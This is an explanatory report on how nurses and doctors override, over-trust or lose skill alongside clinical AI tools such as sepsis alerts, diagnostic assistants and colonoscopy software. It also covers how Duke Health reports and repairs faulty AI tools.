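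Hart then noticed a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Failing kidneys cannot remove extra fluid, which can end up in the lungs. He objected, and when the charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, a drug that would raise the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid.

In an earlier report, Indianapolis Business Journal's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, the patient received a slow infusion of fluids after the doctor stepped in, with no mention of dopamine. The doctor may have ordered both, but if the patient did receive the slow infusion, the dispute was about how much fluid to give and how fast, not whether to give any. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) lists the alert's developer as unknown and gives no date for the event. The hospital told Scientific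 American that it could not comment on a specific case and that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

The alert may well have been correct, since low blood pressure is a common sign of sepsis, but neither report says whether the woman had it. Hart objected to the treatment. The hospital's protocol called for a large dose of fluids when the software raised a flag, and the charge nurse gave the instruction to follow it. A line in the protocol telling staff to check for kidney failure first might have fixed this problem, but a more accurate model would not have.

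Hart could not change the order, only refuse to carry it out, which meant defying a supervisor while a very sick patient waited. The doctor had the authority to choose another treatment, but did so only because the argument was within earshot.

### A leukaemia patient at UC Davis

Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, followed a sepsis alert she believed was wrong. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises her account to the Wall Street Journal. She was sure the software had not taken her patient's leukaemia into account when it flagged him. She said hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol for flagged patients unless a doctor approved an exception, and that she could face discipline if she wrongly overrode the alert. She drew the patient's blood for testing, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test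 was negative for sepsis.

UC Davis described its rules differently. It said the protocol was recommended but not required, and that a nurse who strongly disagreed should use clinical judgement and contact the doctor. It also said it would discipline a nurse for an override only if the decision was "blatantly against standards of care".

In both descriptions the nurse contacts a doctor, but they differ on whether the nurse is asking permission and on what happens after a mistake. Many nurses would regard the sepsis protocol itself as the standard of care, so they might assume that the hospital's exception, though it sounds reasonable, covers anyone who departs from the protocol. Beebe may have misunderstood the rules, but she was a union representative with many years at the hospital, so if she did, newer colleagues probably did too.

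The negative test does not prove that the alert was unreasonable. Even the second version of Epic's model had a positive predictive value (PPV) of only 13% at Michigan, so a hospital that tests every flagged patient should expect mostly negative results. Leukaemia can distort the blood counts that help doctors recognise sepsis, but it also weakens the immune system, which makes a missed infection more dangerous. One blood test to rule out infection seems reasonable, but the burden grows if the software keeps flagging similar patients. In National Nurses United's *National Nurse magazine April-May-June 2024* (2024), Beebe said that the alerts, which came from the hospital's Epic record system, were often wrong and had failed to flag patients she sent to intensive care.

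She also said she could not tell why the software had flagged the patient. If it had shown her an abnormal blood count, she could have told the doctor in one sentence why leukaemia might explain it. Because it gave no reason, she could dispute the score only with her own impression.

### The wearable monitor UC Davis dropped

In 2023 UC Davis began using the BioButton, a small sensor worn on the chest, on patients in its bone marrow transplant unit. The manufacturer, BioIntelliSense, said at the launch that the device takes up to one set of measurements a minute. It tracks heart rate, breathing rate and skin temperature, and its software notifies staff of significant changes.

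Beebe requested a formal discussion with hospital leaders before the launch, as the nurses' union contract allowed. The nurses wanted to know how well the device worked on different body types and how quickly they had to respond to its alerts. Beebe told Scientific American that the leaders had few clear answers. The leaders said the device could help detect bleeding in the brain early, but she pointed out that heart rate, temperature and breathing change late in that kind of stroke. The BioButton does not measure earlier signs, such as slurred speech.

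She found the alerts vague, and many were false alarms. Neither she nor the hospital mentions a protocol that required treatment after an alert, so a nurse could presumably check the patient and take no further action. Each false alarm still took a nurse's attention away from other patients.

UC Davis stopped using the BioButton after about a year. Beebe says nurses noticed trouble in the sickest patients much faster than the device did. UC Davis says that it tested the device alongside its existing monitors and that the alerts offered no clear advantage. This is the best supported of the three accounts, because the nurse and the hospital agree on the main point. Because the old monitors kept running, UC Davis could also compare the device with them and fall back on them when the pilot ended.

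Houston Methodist, a Texas hospital system, kept the same device. A nurse manager there told KFF Health News that some nurses had been nervous about relying on it and checking vital signs less often themselves, but that testing had shown it was accurate and "the staff loves it". A manager may hear fewer complaints than a union representative. The device also seems to have replaced some of the nurses' routine checks in Houston, while at UC Davis it added alerts to monitoring they already had. Nurses will probably tolerate more false alarms from a device that saves them work, but the device will be harder to drop once a ward has given up some of its own checks.

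### Permission to override and the means to do it

A hospital can permit nurses to override AI but make overriding too difficult to be useful. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false, and that bedside staff had to evaluate every one. Kaiser replied that it rigorously tests its tools and that care teams still make the decisions.

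If Mitchell's estimate is right, these alerts were far more accurate than Epic's sepsis alert at Michigan, though the two tools may not look for the same problems. Much of his complaint was about paperwork. He told National Nurses United that he had to call the attending doctor about an alert, that both of them then wrote a report, and that false alerts could take up nearly an hour. A busy nurse has a good reason to comply with an alert if complying takes only a blood test and dismissing it takes a phone call and a report.

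Hospitals also have a good reason to make sepsis protocols hard to refuse. Before Duke University Hospital introduced its own AI alert, only 51% of patients who developed sepsis in its emergency department received antibiotics, a lactate test and blood cultures within three hours. Some nurses who are sure a patient does not have sepsis will be wrong, and delaying treatment could be fatal.

When a nurse disagrees with an AI alert, a protocol could set different rules for different steps. A blood test can usually go ahead while the nurse and doctor discuss the alert. A large dose of fluid for a dialysis patient is much harder to undo, so the nurse should be able to hold it until a doctor has looked. Holding it only works if the protocol names a doctor who will answer within minutes. Otherwise the nurse must choose between giving a treatment that seems dangerous and leaving a possible case of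 sepsis untreated.

Nurses can also make a better case against an alert when they can see why the software raised it. *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026) gives an example from Goettl, a chief nursing officer, in which a patient's heart rate rises from 87 to 92, 107 and then 125 over six hours. A nurse who sees those four readings, rather than only "high risk", can check for a specific cause, such as whether the patient has just been walking or is in pain.

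The fear of discipline is harder to measure. Becker's Hospital Review cites a National Nurses United survey of 1,042 nurses, 24% of whom said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. In a later survey by the union, 40% of nurses whose hospitals used automated predictions said they could not modify the scores to reflect their own judgement, according to Advisory Board (2024). The 40% figure probably overstates the problem, because a nurse who cannot edit a score may still be free to ignore it.

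The union, National Nurses United, is a party to this dispute, and its press release on the later survey called for an immediate pause on AI in health care. Still, the answers describe what nurses believe about their hospitals' rules, and a nurse who expects to be punished for an override will avoid one even if the written policy allows it. Becker's Hospital Review also reports that clinicians warned that penalties for overriding would make staff rely more on the software. A Michigan nurse who trains others said newer nurses already often trust the algorithm over their own observations.

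### The AI Now report

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) offers wider evidence that nurses have little say over the tools they use. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, published the report in November. Wells and Park held eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states and a workshop with about 60 nurses, according to a summary by the Chinese news service Gelonghui (格隆汇, 2026). All the participants belonged to National Nurses United. Wells and Park acknowledge that the sample is too small to show how common these experiences are or to compare types of hospital.

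They used the focus groups, the workshop and industry sources to list AI tools that a nurse might encounter in a day, then examined three closely: a scheduling program, a patient monitor and Epic's charting software. They conclude that hospitals often expect nurses to work with untested tools without telling them who is responsible for errors. They support this with the union's survey and the Scientific American article that contains Hart's and Beebe's accounts, so the report is not fully independent of either source.

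Its most detailed complaints concern Timpani, the scheduling program, which is not clinical AI because it does not advise on care. Nurses said it had scheduled someone for six shifts in a row, ignored requests for time off and once left an intensive care unit badly short of staff. HCA Healthcare, which uses Timpani in more than 130 hospitals, replied that the opinions of 16 union members cannot measure the software's effectiveness and that the program has saved nurse managers a lot of time.

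HCA is right about the sample, but 16 people are enough to show that a problem can occur. Understaffing also affects overrides directly, because a nurse with too many patients has less time to examine the one the software flagged and less time to find a doctor.

Wells and Park also argue that judging an AI tool only by technical benchmarks is too narrow, because a tool that works can still shift power from nurses to companies and managers. The Nevada case supports part of this, since an alert that may have been accurate still made a nurse's objection look like disobedience. But a hospital that ignored accuracy could not tell a nurse's justified objection from a mistaken one.

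### Alerts that wait for someone to agree

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina introduced an alert system called Sepsis Watch in its emergency department in November 2018. The software recalculates every patient's risk each hour and displays it on a tablet carried by a nurse from the rapid response team, which responds when patients suddenly get worse. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020) report in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that the nurse reads the chart of anyone at high risk and phones the senior emergency doctor. The patient goes on the treatment list only if the doctor reviews the case and agrees.

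At Duke, two people consider each alert before there is any order, so nobody has to defy an order to override the software. The designers also limited the workload by agreeing on a maximum of four high-risk alerts an hour for the one nurse on duty. On an average day, about 7 patients were at high risk and another 14 already met the criteria for sepsis. During a three-month silent evaluation, the designers told clinical leaders to contact a patient's team if they saw someone who needed immediate help.

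Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors a few months after the launch. The nurses thought the model was accurate, but the doctors were less impressed. One said that a call from Sepsis Watch reliably came an hour after they ordered blood cultures, so the software was reacting to a suspicion they already had. Another had sent at least two patients to intensive care without ever getting a call about them. Doctors said they paid more attention to a phone call than to a pop-up, but the calls interrupted them, and a nurse might need an hour or two to reach a doctor busy with an emergency. Some nurses also waited for more test results before calling, which shortened the early warning.

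Duke's design makes it easy to dismiss a correct warning. One nurse said that if the doctor was not worried about sepsis, "I don't try to argue with them", because the doctor had seen the patient and the nurse had only seen a screen. Nurses at Duke may find it hard to challenge a doctor, whereas the protocol at St. Rose made it hard for nurses there to reject the software's alerts.

Neither Duke paper reports whether patients did better. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, later tested the model on 205,005 encounters at another health system, Summa Health, and found AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.96 across four sites. This suggests the model ranks patients well outside Duke, but the study did not test the phone calls. The project took about 8,000 hours of staff time, which few smaller hospitals could spare.

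The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) at Johns Hopkins tells clinicians which factors triggered an alert and asks them to evaluate it. Smith reports in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* that the software raised alerts in nearly 32,000 cases over two years at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated almost 90% of the alerts and confirmed 38% of those as sepsis, leaving roughly 18,000 that they evaluated but did not confirm. They kept responding to the alerts, so frequent overrides need not destroy trust in a tool if each one is quick and staff can see the reason for the alert.

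The software caught 82% of the 9,805 sepsis cases that researchers identified afterwards. About a quarter of the alerts were right by the researchers' count, and 38% by the clinicians' own judgement. When clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours, patients with sepsis got their first antibiotic order almost two hours sooner than other patients with sepsis. The researchers adjusted for how sick the patients were, but clinicians probably confirm the obvious cases fastest and would have treated those quickly without the software.

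A sepsis alert at UC San Diego addresses the problem of unusual patients, which both Hart and Beebe faced. It goes to emergency nurses, who can pass it on to a doctor. Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024) reports that the software sends no alert if another condition explains the patient's signs better, and that it can label a case indeterminate when it is unlike any the software has processed. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* compared two emergency departments before and after the launch. In-hospital sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 percentage points, and the share of patients who received the full set of recommended treatments rose by 5.0 points. Nurses reported notifying a doctor in only about 55% of cases, and those patients got antibiotics sooner. Other changes in the same period could account for some of the improvement.

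CONCERN, a system that uses nurses' records, has stronger evidence from a randomised study. Its developers at Columbia University noticed that nurses check on a patient more often, and write notes such as "seems off", before the patient visibly gets worse. The software turns this behaviour into a green, yellow or red score. According to CU Anschutz's *Nurses power AI model to improve care of hospitalized patients*, the study covered nearly 60,000 patients at two health systems, and the risk of death was 35.6% lower for patients whose care teams had the scores. These patients were also more likely to go to intensive care unexpectedly, which the researchers attribute to staff acting sooner. The study excluded cancer and transplant units, so it does not show whether the system would work on a ward like Beebe's.

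### Override rights in contracts and policies

National Nurses United has proposed that nurses have the right to override AI when clinically appropriate "without the threat of discipline or discharge". The proposal addresses the fear that Beebe described and limits the right to decisions within a nurse's scope of practice. It is part of a list of demands, not a contract. The contract clause at UC Davis entitled nurses to a discussion before a new technology arrived, but not to a veto, and the reports do not mention any clause on individual overrides.

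The American Nurses Association wants nurses to be "the final authority in all care decisions", according to HIT Consultant. Taken literally, this goes too far, because doctors order most treatments and a doctor settled the dispute in Nevada. A narrower rule would have been enough there, one that lets nurses hold off on a treatment called for by an alert or protocol until a doctor has considered their objection.

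In its official statements, the University of California, which runs UC Davis, emphasises review before a tool arrives. Nurses sit on the committees that choose new technology, and a nursing informatics leader at the university's San Francisco hospital says that a clinician must review and validate what any AI tool suggests. This is a good principle, but it does not tell a nurse who disagrees with an alert whom to call, how long to wait or what to write down. A hospital could answer those questions on the alert screen, with a doctor's number and a box for the nurse's reason. The recorded reasons would help protect nurses who made a careful decision, and would show the AI governance committee which patients the software repeatedly gets wrong.

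## Experiments with wrong AI advice and with AI withdrawn

The Nevada nurse refused to give fluids because he had noticed a dialysis catheter. Clinicians can override wrong advice only if they notice that it is wrong, and researchers have tested whether they do by giving them wrong advice on purpose. A fallback requires staff who can still do the work without the software. To find out whether doctors can, a group in Poland compared their results without AI before and after an AI tool arrived.

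### Biased predictions and explanations

In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (JAMA, 2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave clinicians nine written cases of patients whose lungs were suddenly failing and asked them to decide whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states took part in 2022 and early 2023. Each saw six predictions from an AI model, and about half also saw explanations of them.

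With a standard model and explanations, diagnostic accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher than without AI. With a systematically biased model, it was 11.3 points lower than without AI, and explanations did not prevent the harm. If the two effects add up, a tool would have to mislead clinicians about roughly 28% of patients before overall accuracy fell below the level without AI. A hospital's average accuracy could therefore improve while a sizeable minority of patients got worse diagnoses than they would have without the tool.

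Other research gives little reason to rely on explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced it. The second gain was small enough to be due to chance. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, cites a study in which explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained errors.

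The explanations in the JAMA study were visual, and a highlighted patch on an image is hard to check. A list of the readings that triggered an alert may work better.

Experience gives some protection against wrong AI advice, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that used no real AI. The researchers told 27 radiologists that a new AI product had suggested a BI-RADS rating, the standard measure of how suspicious a breast image looks, for each of 50 mammograms. They made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

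| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced group rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly. Some of these errors were probably ratings one step too high or too low on the scale rather than missed cancers. Still, these specialists were looking at the mammograms themselves, and most would have done better to ignore the suggestion.

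### Faulty advice from ChatGPT-4o

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

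In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, graders who did not know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with the faulty set of advice, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with the faulty set.

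Both groups got sound advice on three of the cases, so the other three presumably account for most of the gap. If those three account for all of it, the doctors chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the cases with errors. They evidently caught or ignored many of the errors, but a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch them needs a much higher rate.

The trial had no group working without AI, so the size of the harm is uncertain. Some of the gap may come from doctors losing the AI's help rather than from bad advice. The trial also did not include untrained doctors, so the training may have helped somewhat. Because the researchers planted the errors, the results do not show how often ChatGPT-4o or newer models make mistakes.

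*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased answers removed much of that benefit, and asking the model to reason step by step did not restore it.

### Errors that doctors left in discharge summaries

Editing an AI draft is a different task from weighing a suggested diagnosis, because the errors are scattered through a document that is mostly right. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, describes an October 2026 preprint on this problem. At a children's emergency department, researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive a discharge document that doctors either assembled from standard templates or edited from a language model's draft. The model was open-weight,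 meaning anyone can download it, and ran on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 documents, 58 of them AI-assisted.

Doctors changed 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements that the model had added, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations that it had expanded wrongly. An abbreviation such as "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate. A wrong expansion may be harder to notice than an invented symptom because it is a real medical term in roughly the right place, while an invented symptom may clash with what the doctor remembers about the child.

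The signed documents therefore still contained 20 errors of these two kinds, about one for every three documents. A hospital that counted edits would have missed this, because doctors had changed 83% of the drafts and appeared to be checking them carefully. Yesil recommends comparing the original drafts with the signed versions. Somebody would also have to check both against the patient's record, since an error that no doctor changed appears in both versions.

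The errors seem to have done little harm. Reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records, and families in both groups understood their instructions equally well. But 58 AI-assisted documents are too few to rule out serious errors in as many as one in twenty.

Clinicians also make mistakes when they write summaries themselves. In a comparison described in Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries*, doctors approved 92% of AI-generated summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of those written by clinicians. The AI summaries were also less likely to contain potentially harmful omissions or inaccuracies. Approval alone is weak evidence, because doctors in the children's trial approved many wrong abbreviations, but the AI drafts could still be better on average than the documents they replace.

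Careful checking also takes time. *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation* reports a 2025 pilot trial in which 17 doctors at Kyoto University Hospital wrote documents for simulated patients. Those who edited AI drafts spent about a minute less on each discharge summary than those who started from scratch, but the difference could be due to chance. They spent longer on referrals. If a hospital expects AI drafts to save much more time than that, the savings may depend on doctors not reading the drafts closely.

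### Correct advice that doctors rejected

Doctors also reject advice that would have corrected their own mistakes. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error among 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions unaided, then saw an answer from CORA, an AI assistant running on the open-weight model Llama-4 Scout. CORA searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. The doctors judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

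The doctors' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 171 decisions, the doctor had been wrong and CORA was right, and the doctor did not adopt the correct answer in 61 of these (36%). In 48 decisions, the doctor had been right and CORA was wrong, and the doctor gave up the correct answer in 17 of these (35%). The two rates were almost the same, but wrongly rejecting advice led to more errors because CORA was right far more often than the doctor when they disagreed.

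The citations seemed to influence both decisions. Doctors adopted 77% of CORA's useful corrections when they thought at least one citation supported its answer, and 34% when they thought none did. But they also gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases when a citation seemed to support CORA's wrong one, and in 2 of 25 when none did.

Trusting the citations was usually sensible. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most of the doctors asked thought a citation supported its answer, and on 65.8% of the other questions. But a genuine source can appear to support a wrong answer and mislead doctors. These groups are also small, and doctors who already found an answer convincing may have judged its citations generously, so the citations may not be what changed their minds.

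An earlier trial provides indirect evidence that doctors leave good advice unused. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors given access to GPT-4 with doctors using ordinary resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the trial included 50 doctors, the median score was 76% for those with the model and 74% for those without it, and the model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some doctors probably rejected correct suggestions, and others may have asked the model unhelpful questions.

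This complicates the argument for easier overrides, because a hospital that stops requiring paperwork for overrides will probably get more mistaken ones as well as more justified ones. It needs to record both, since reviewing incidents caused by bad advice would not show how often staff dismissed good advice.

### From written cases to a hospital ward

Most of these experiments used written cases or still images. The participants knew they were in a study, and they had the relevant facts in front of them. They could not examine the patient, ask a colleague or wait for a blood test. On a ward, a later test result might expose a wrong diagnosis before it did harm, so the experiments may exaggerate the danger.

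They may also understate it, because frequent errors could make doctors more suspicious than they would be of a tool that is rarely wrong. The advice was wrong for half the cases in the Pakistani trial's faulty set and for 12 of the last 40 mammograms.

Some newer studies are more realistic. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested an assistant that made suggestions by voice while doctors were still questioning the patient. It also found signs of overreliance. Advice that arrives this early can influence which questions the doctor asks next, which cannot happen in a written case that supplies all the facts.

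In a working emergency department, the more common problem may be that doctors don't look at the advice. Yesil's *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (2026) describes a four-week study of 1,138 patients in two units, where doctors could use SHAKED, a decision aid built on several language models. Experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate. But doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and the odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. At that rate, the odds after four hours were about a quarter of those at the start of the shift.

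Tired doctors who don't open an optional tool avoid its errors, but they also lose its help when they are most likely to make mistakes themselves. An automatic alert would not have this problem, though staff can still ignore it. An experiment that shows the advice to every doctor provides little evidence about either situation.

### Warning lights and independent first opinions

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way to make doctors more selective about which AI advice they follow. They gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and deliberately put clinically significant errors in three of the recommendations. Half the doctors also got two kinds of warning. The first showed ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests. The second gave each recommendation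 an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families.

Doctors who got the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covered cases with both sound and faulty advice, so the gain already accounts for any good recommendations that doctors rejected because of the warnings. This is the most encouraging result for any of the remedies, although the trial cannot separate the effect of the general warning from that of the traffic light.

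The traffic light also depends on other models detecting the error. They can probably detect a mistake planted by a researcher more easily than one that several models would make because they were trained on similar texts. A hospital should test such a signal on its own tool's errors before relying on it. Otherwise, a green light could make doctors less careful about the errors that all the models share.

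Another possible remedy is for clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Patients trusted AI-supported decisions more when doctors worked in this order, but there is less evidence that it prevents errors. All the doctors in the CORA study answered unaided first, and they still gave up a correct answer in about a third of the cases where CORA was wrong. They might have done worse without that step, but the study had no comparison group that skipped it.

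*AI Consilium* cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues that tested the AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI did not automatically do better than the AI alone. Average results like these may not show what happens in the few cases where the AI is wrong, where the order of opinions should matter most.

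Recording an opinion first takes little effort when a radiologist can read a scan before opening the software's result. The hospital could also use these records to check how often the tool changed a doctor's mind and whether those changes were justified. Recording an opinion first is harder with a sepsis alert, because the alert may reach a nurse who has not yet seen the patient.

### Polish colonoscopies after AI arrived

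Even a clinician who rejects every wrong suggestion may do worse when the tool is unavailable. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

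The centres introduced ENDO-AID, Olympus software that marks possible growths on the screen, in late 2021. As part of a trial, they switched it on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction to give doctors time to get used to the software.

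| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the introduction of AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the introduction, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After the introduction, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. Most of them found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, which suggests that the missed growths were mostly less dangerous, but advanced adenomas were too rare for a firm conclusion.

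Patients in the trial were not asked for consent because the device was approved and minimally invasive and the project aimed to improve screening. A review board also exempted the later analysis because it was observational and used no identifiable data. Both decisions seem reasonable, but they were based on the assumption that colonoscopy without AI was the safe, familiar alternative. If using the tool changes how doctors work without it, patients examined on days when it is off also face a risk.

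### Other explanations for the fall

Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the analysis rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have differed in unrecorded ways, especially since the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of the patients examined without AI. The fall remained after adjusting for age and sex, but this adjustment could not correct for unrecorded differences.

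Busier doctors may also have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. Those data could have shown whether doctors were less thorough after the AI was introduced, but not whether the software or the workload was the cause.

Lost skill alone also does not easily explain the results of examinations with AI on. Their detection rate was 25.3%, below the 28.4% the doctors achieved before they had any software, although this difference could be chance. One would expect the software to compensate for at least some inattention. A change in patients or workload would have lowered the rate on days with and without AI.

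Chance probably exaggerated the fall at some centres. The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest drop, 12.1 percentage points. An unusually high rate in one quarter tends to be followed by a more typical rate, whether or not new software is introduced.

Even if AI caused the fall, three months seems too short for doctors with decades of practice to forget what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less motivated and focused when the software was off. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and another in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected computer support. If the problem is attention, it may be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

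The study also gives reason to ask whether trials overstate the benefit of AI. A pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials found that AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. In Poland, comparing only the examinations done after AI was introduced would also have favoured AI, with detection rates of 25.3% with it and 22.4% without it, even though both were lower than the rate before its introduction. If doctors in the randomised trials had become less attentive when the software was off, some of the apparent benefit came from a weaker comparison group.

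### Follow-up and practice without the tool

Later publications have not settled the matter. In a December 2025 reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori called their work "hypothesis-generating" and said new trials should determine whether the effect is genuine. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, describes that study as "a reassuring signal" about AI in colonoscopy. The Polish result is a good reason to measure unaided performance, though it does not yet provide a reliable estimate of how much that performance declines.

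In one of the letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may simply shift their attention. If software reliably spots growths, a doctor can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do about each growth. This does no harm while the software works, but becomes unsafe if nobody preserves the skills needed when the software is missing or misleading.

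Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule periods of "AI-off practice", either in routine work or in simulation. Another letter recommends similar sessions for trainees, who may never have learned to work without the software. These proposals are untested. If the tool works, real patients treated during AI-off practice go without its help. Simulation avoids this problem but may not reproduce the boredom and interruptions of an ordinary day.

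It is unclear how far the Polish result applies to a sepsis alert, because one doctor looks for adenomas on a screen, while several people observe a ward patient over many hours. The Polish doctors also continued to work without AI on some days. Nurses whose ward has relied on an alert for years may have had no such practice, so their unaided performance could fall further, and a written plan for an outage would not reveal this.

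A ward could hide the sepsis alert from bedside nurses for an occasional shift while another clinician watches it and steps in if the nurses miss a case. The nurses would get practice with some protection for patients, and the hospital would learn how many cases they recognise without the alert.

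## Reporting, pausing and replacing AI tools at Duke Health

A doctor can protect one patient by rejecting a wrong AI suggestion, but to protect later patients, the doctor must also tell someone who can fix the tool or switch it off. Duke Health, the North Carolina health system that introduced Sepsis Watch, has a procedure for this, which Joyce and colleagues described in March 2026. One of them works in Duke Health's AI governance programme, so this is partly the organisation's own account. They describe how the procedure is meant to work, but don't say how many reports staff have filed or how long repairs took.

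### One report, from flag to repair

Suppose an AI-written summary at Duke lists a blood thinner that the patient has never taken, and a nurse catches the error before anyone acts on it. The nurse files a report in the Safety Reporting System, which staff already use for other threats to patients, and ticks a box, called an AI flag, to show that AI played a part. Because the flag is part of the existing system, staff don't have to learn a second one or decide which to use.

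After a flagged report, a clinical reviewer from the AI side and a central monitor from the governance team join the hospital's usual review. They work with the tool's two named owners, one clinical and one responsible for the model. In this example, the model owner might discover that the software took the drug's name from a note about the patient's father. The clinical owner might warn other wards to check medication lists until the vendor fixes the fault.

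The clinical reviewer records what happened, how severe it was, what caused it and what the owners did about it. The record also covers near misses, where harm could have happened but did not. These are more common than injuries, so they can reveal a weakness before it hurts anyone. Severe events go to the leaders of AI governance "in a timely fashion", a vague deadline for a tool that may affect new patients every hour.

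Complaints that do not involve safety, such as a tool being confusing or not fitting the way a ward works, go into a central repository. Someone needs to read these alongside the safety reports, because staff can easily miss a confusing alert.

Dashboards then show leaders how many events each tool has had, where they happened, and whether they caused harm. Duke adjusts the counts to make them comparable, though Joyce and colleagues do not explain how. One way would be to divide by the number of outputs. A tool with 12 reports from 60,000 outputs has 2 per 10,000, while one with 3 reports from 1,500 outputs has 20 per 10,000. Even adjusted counts include only the errors that somebody noticed and reported, so they are not error rates. A ward may have many reports because its tool is bad or because its nurses are unusually careful.

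### Errors that nobody reports

Patients and families are often the first to notice harm in hospitals, but Joyce and colleagues point out that most clinical AI is invisible to them. Patients can see that a pill is the wrong colour, but not that their risk score is too low. If nobody comes for three hours as a result, their complaint will probably not mention software. Telling patients about AI would help a little, but they still could not tell whether a late nurse was busy or had received no alert.

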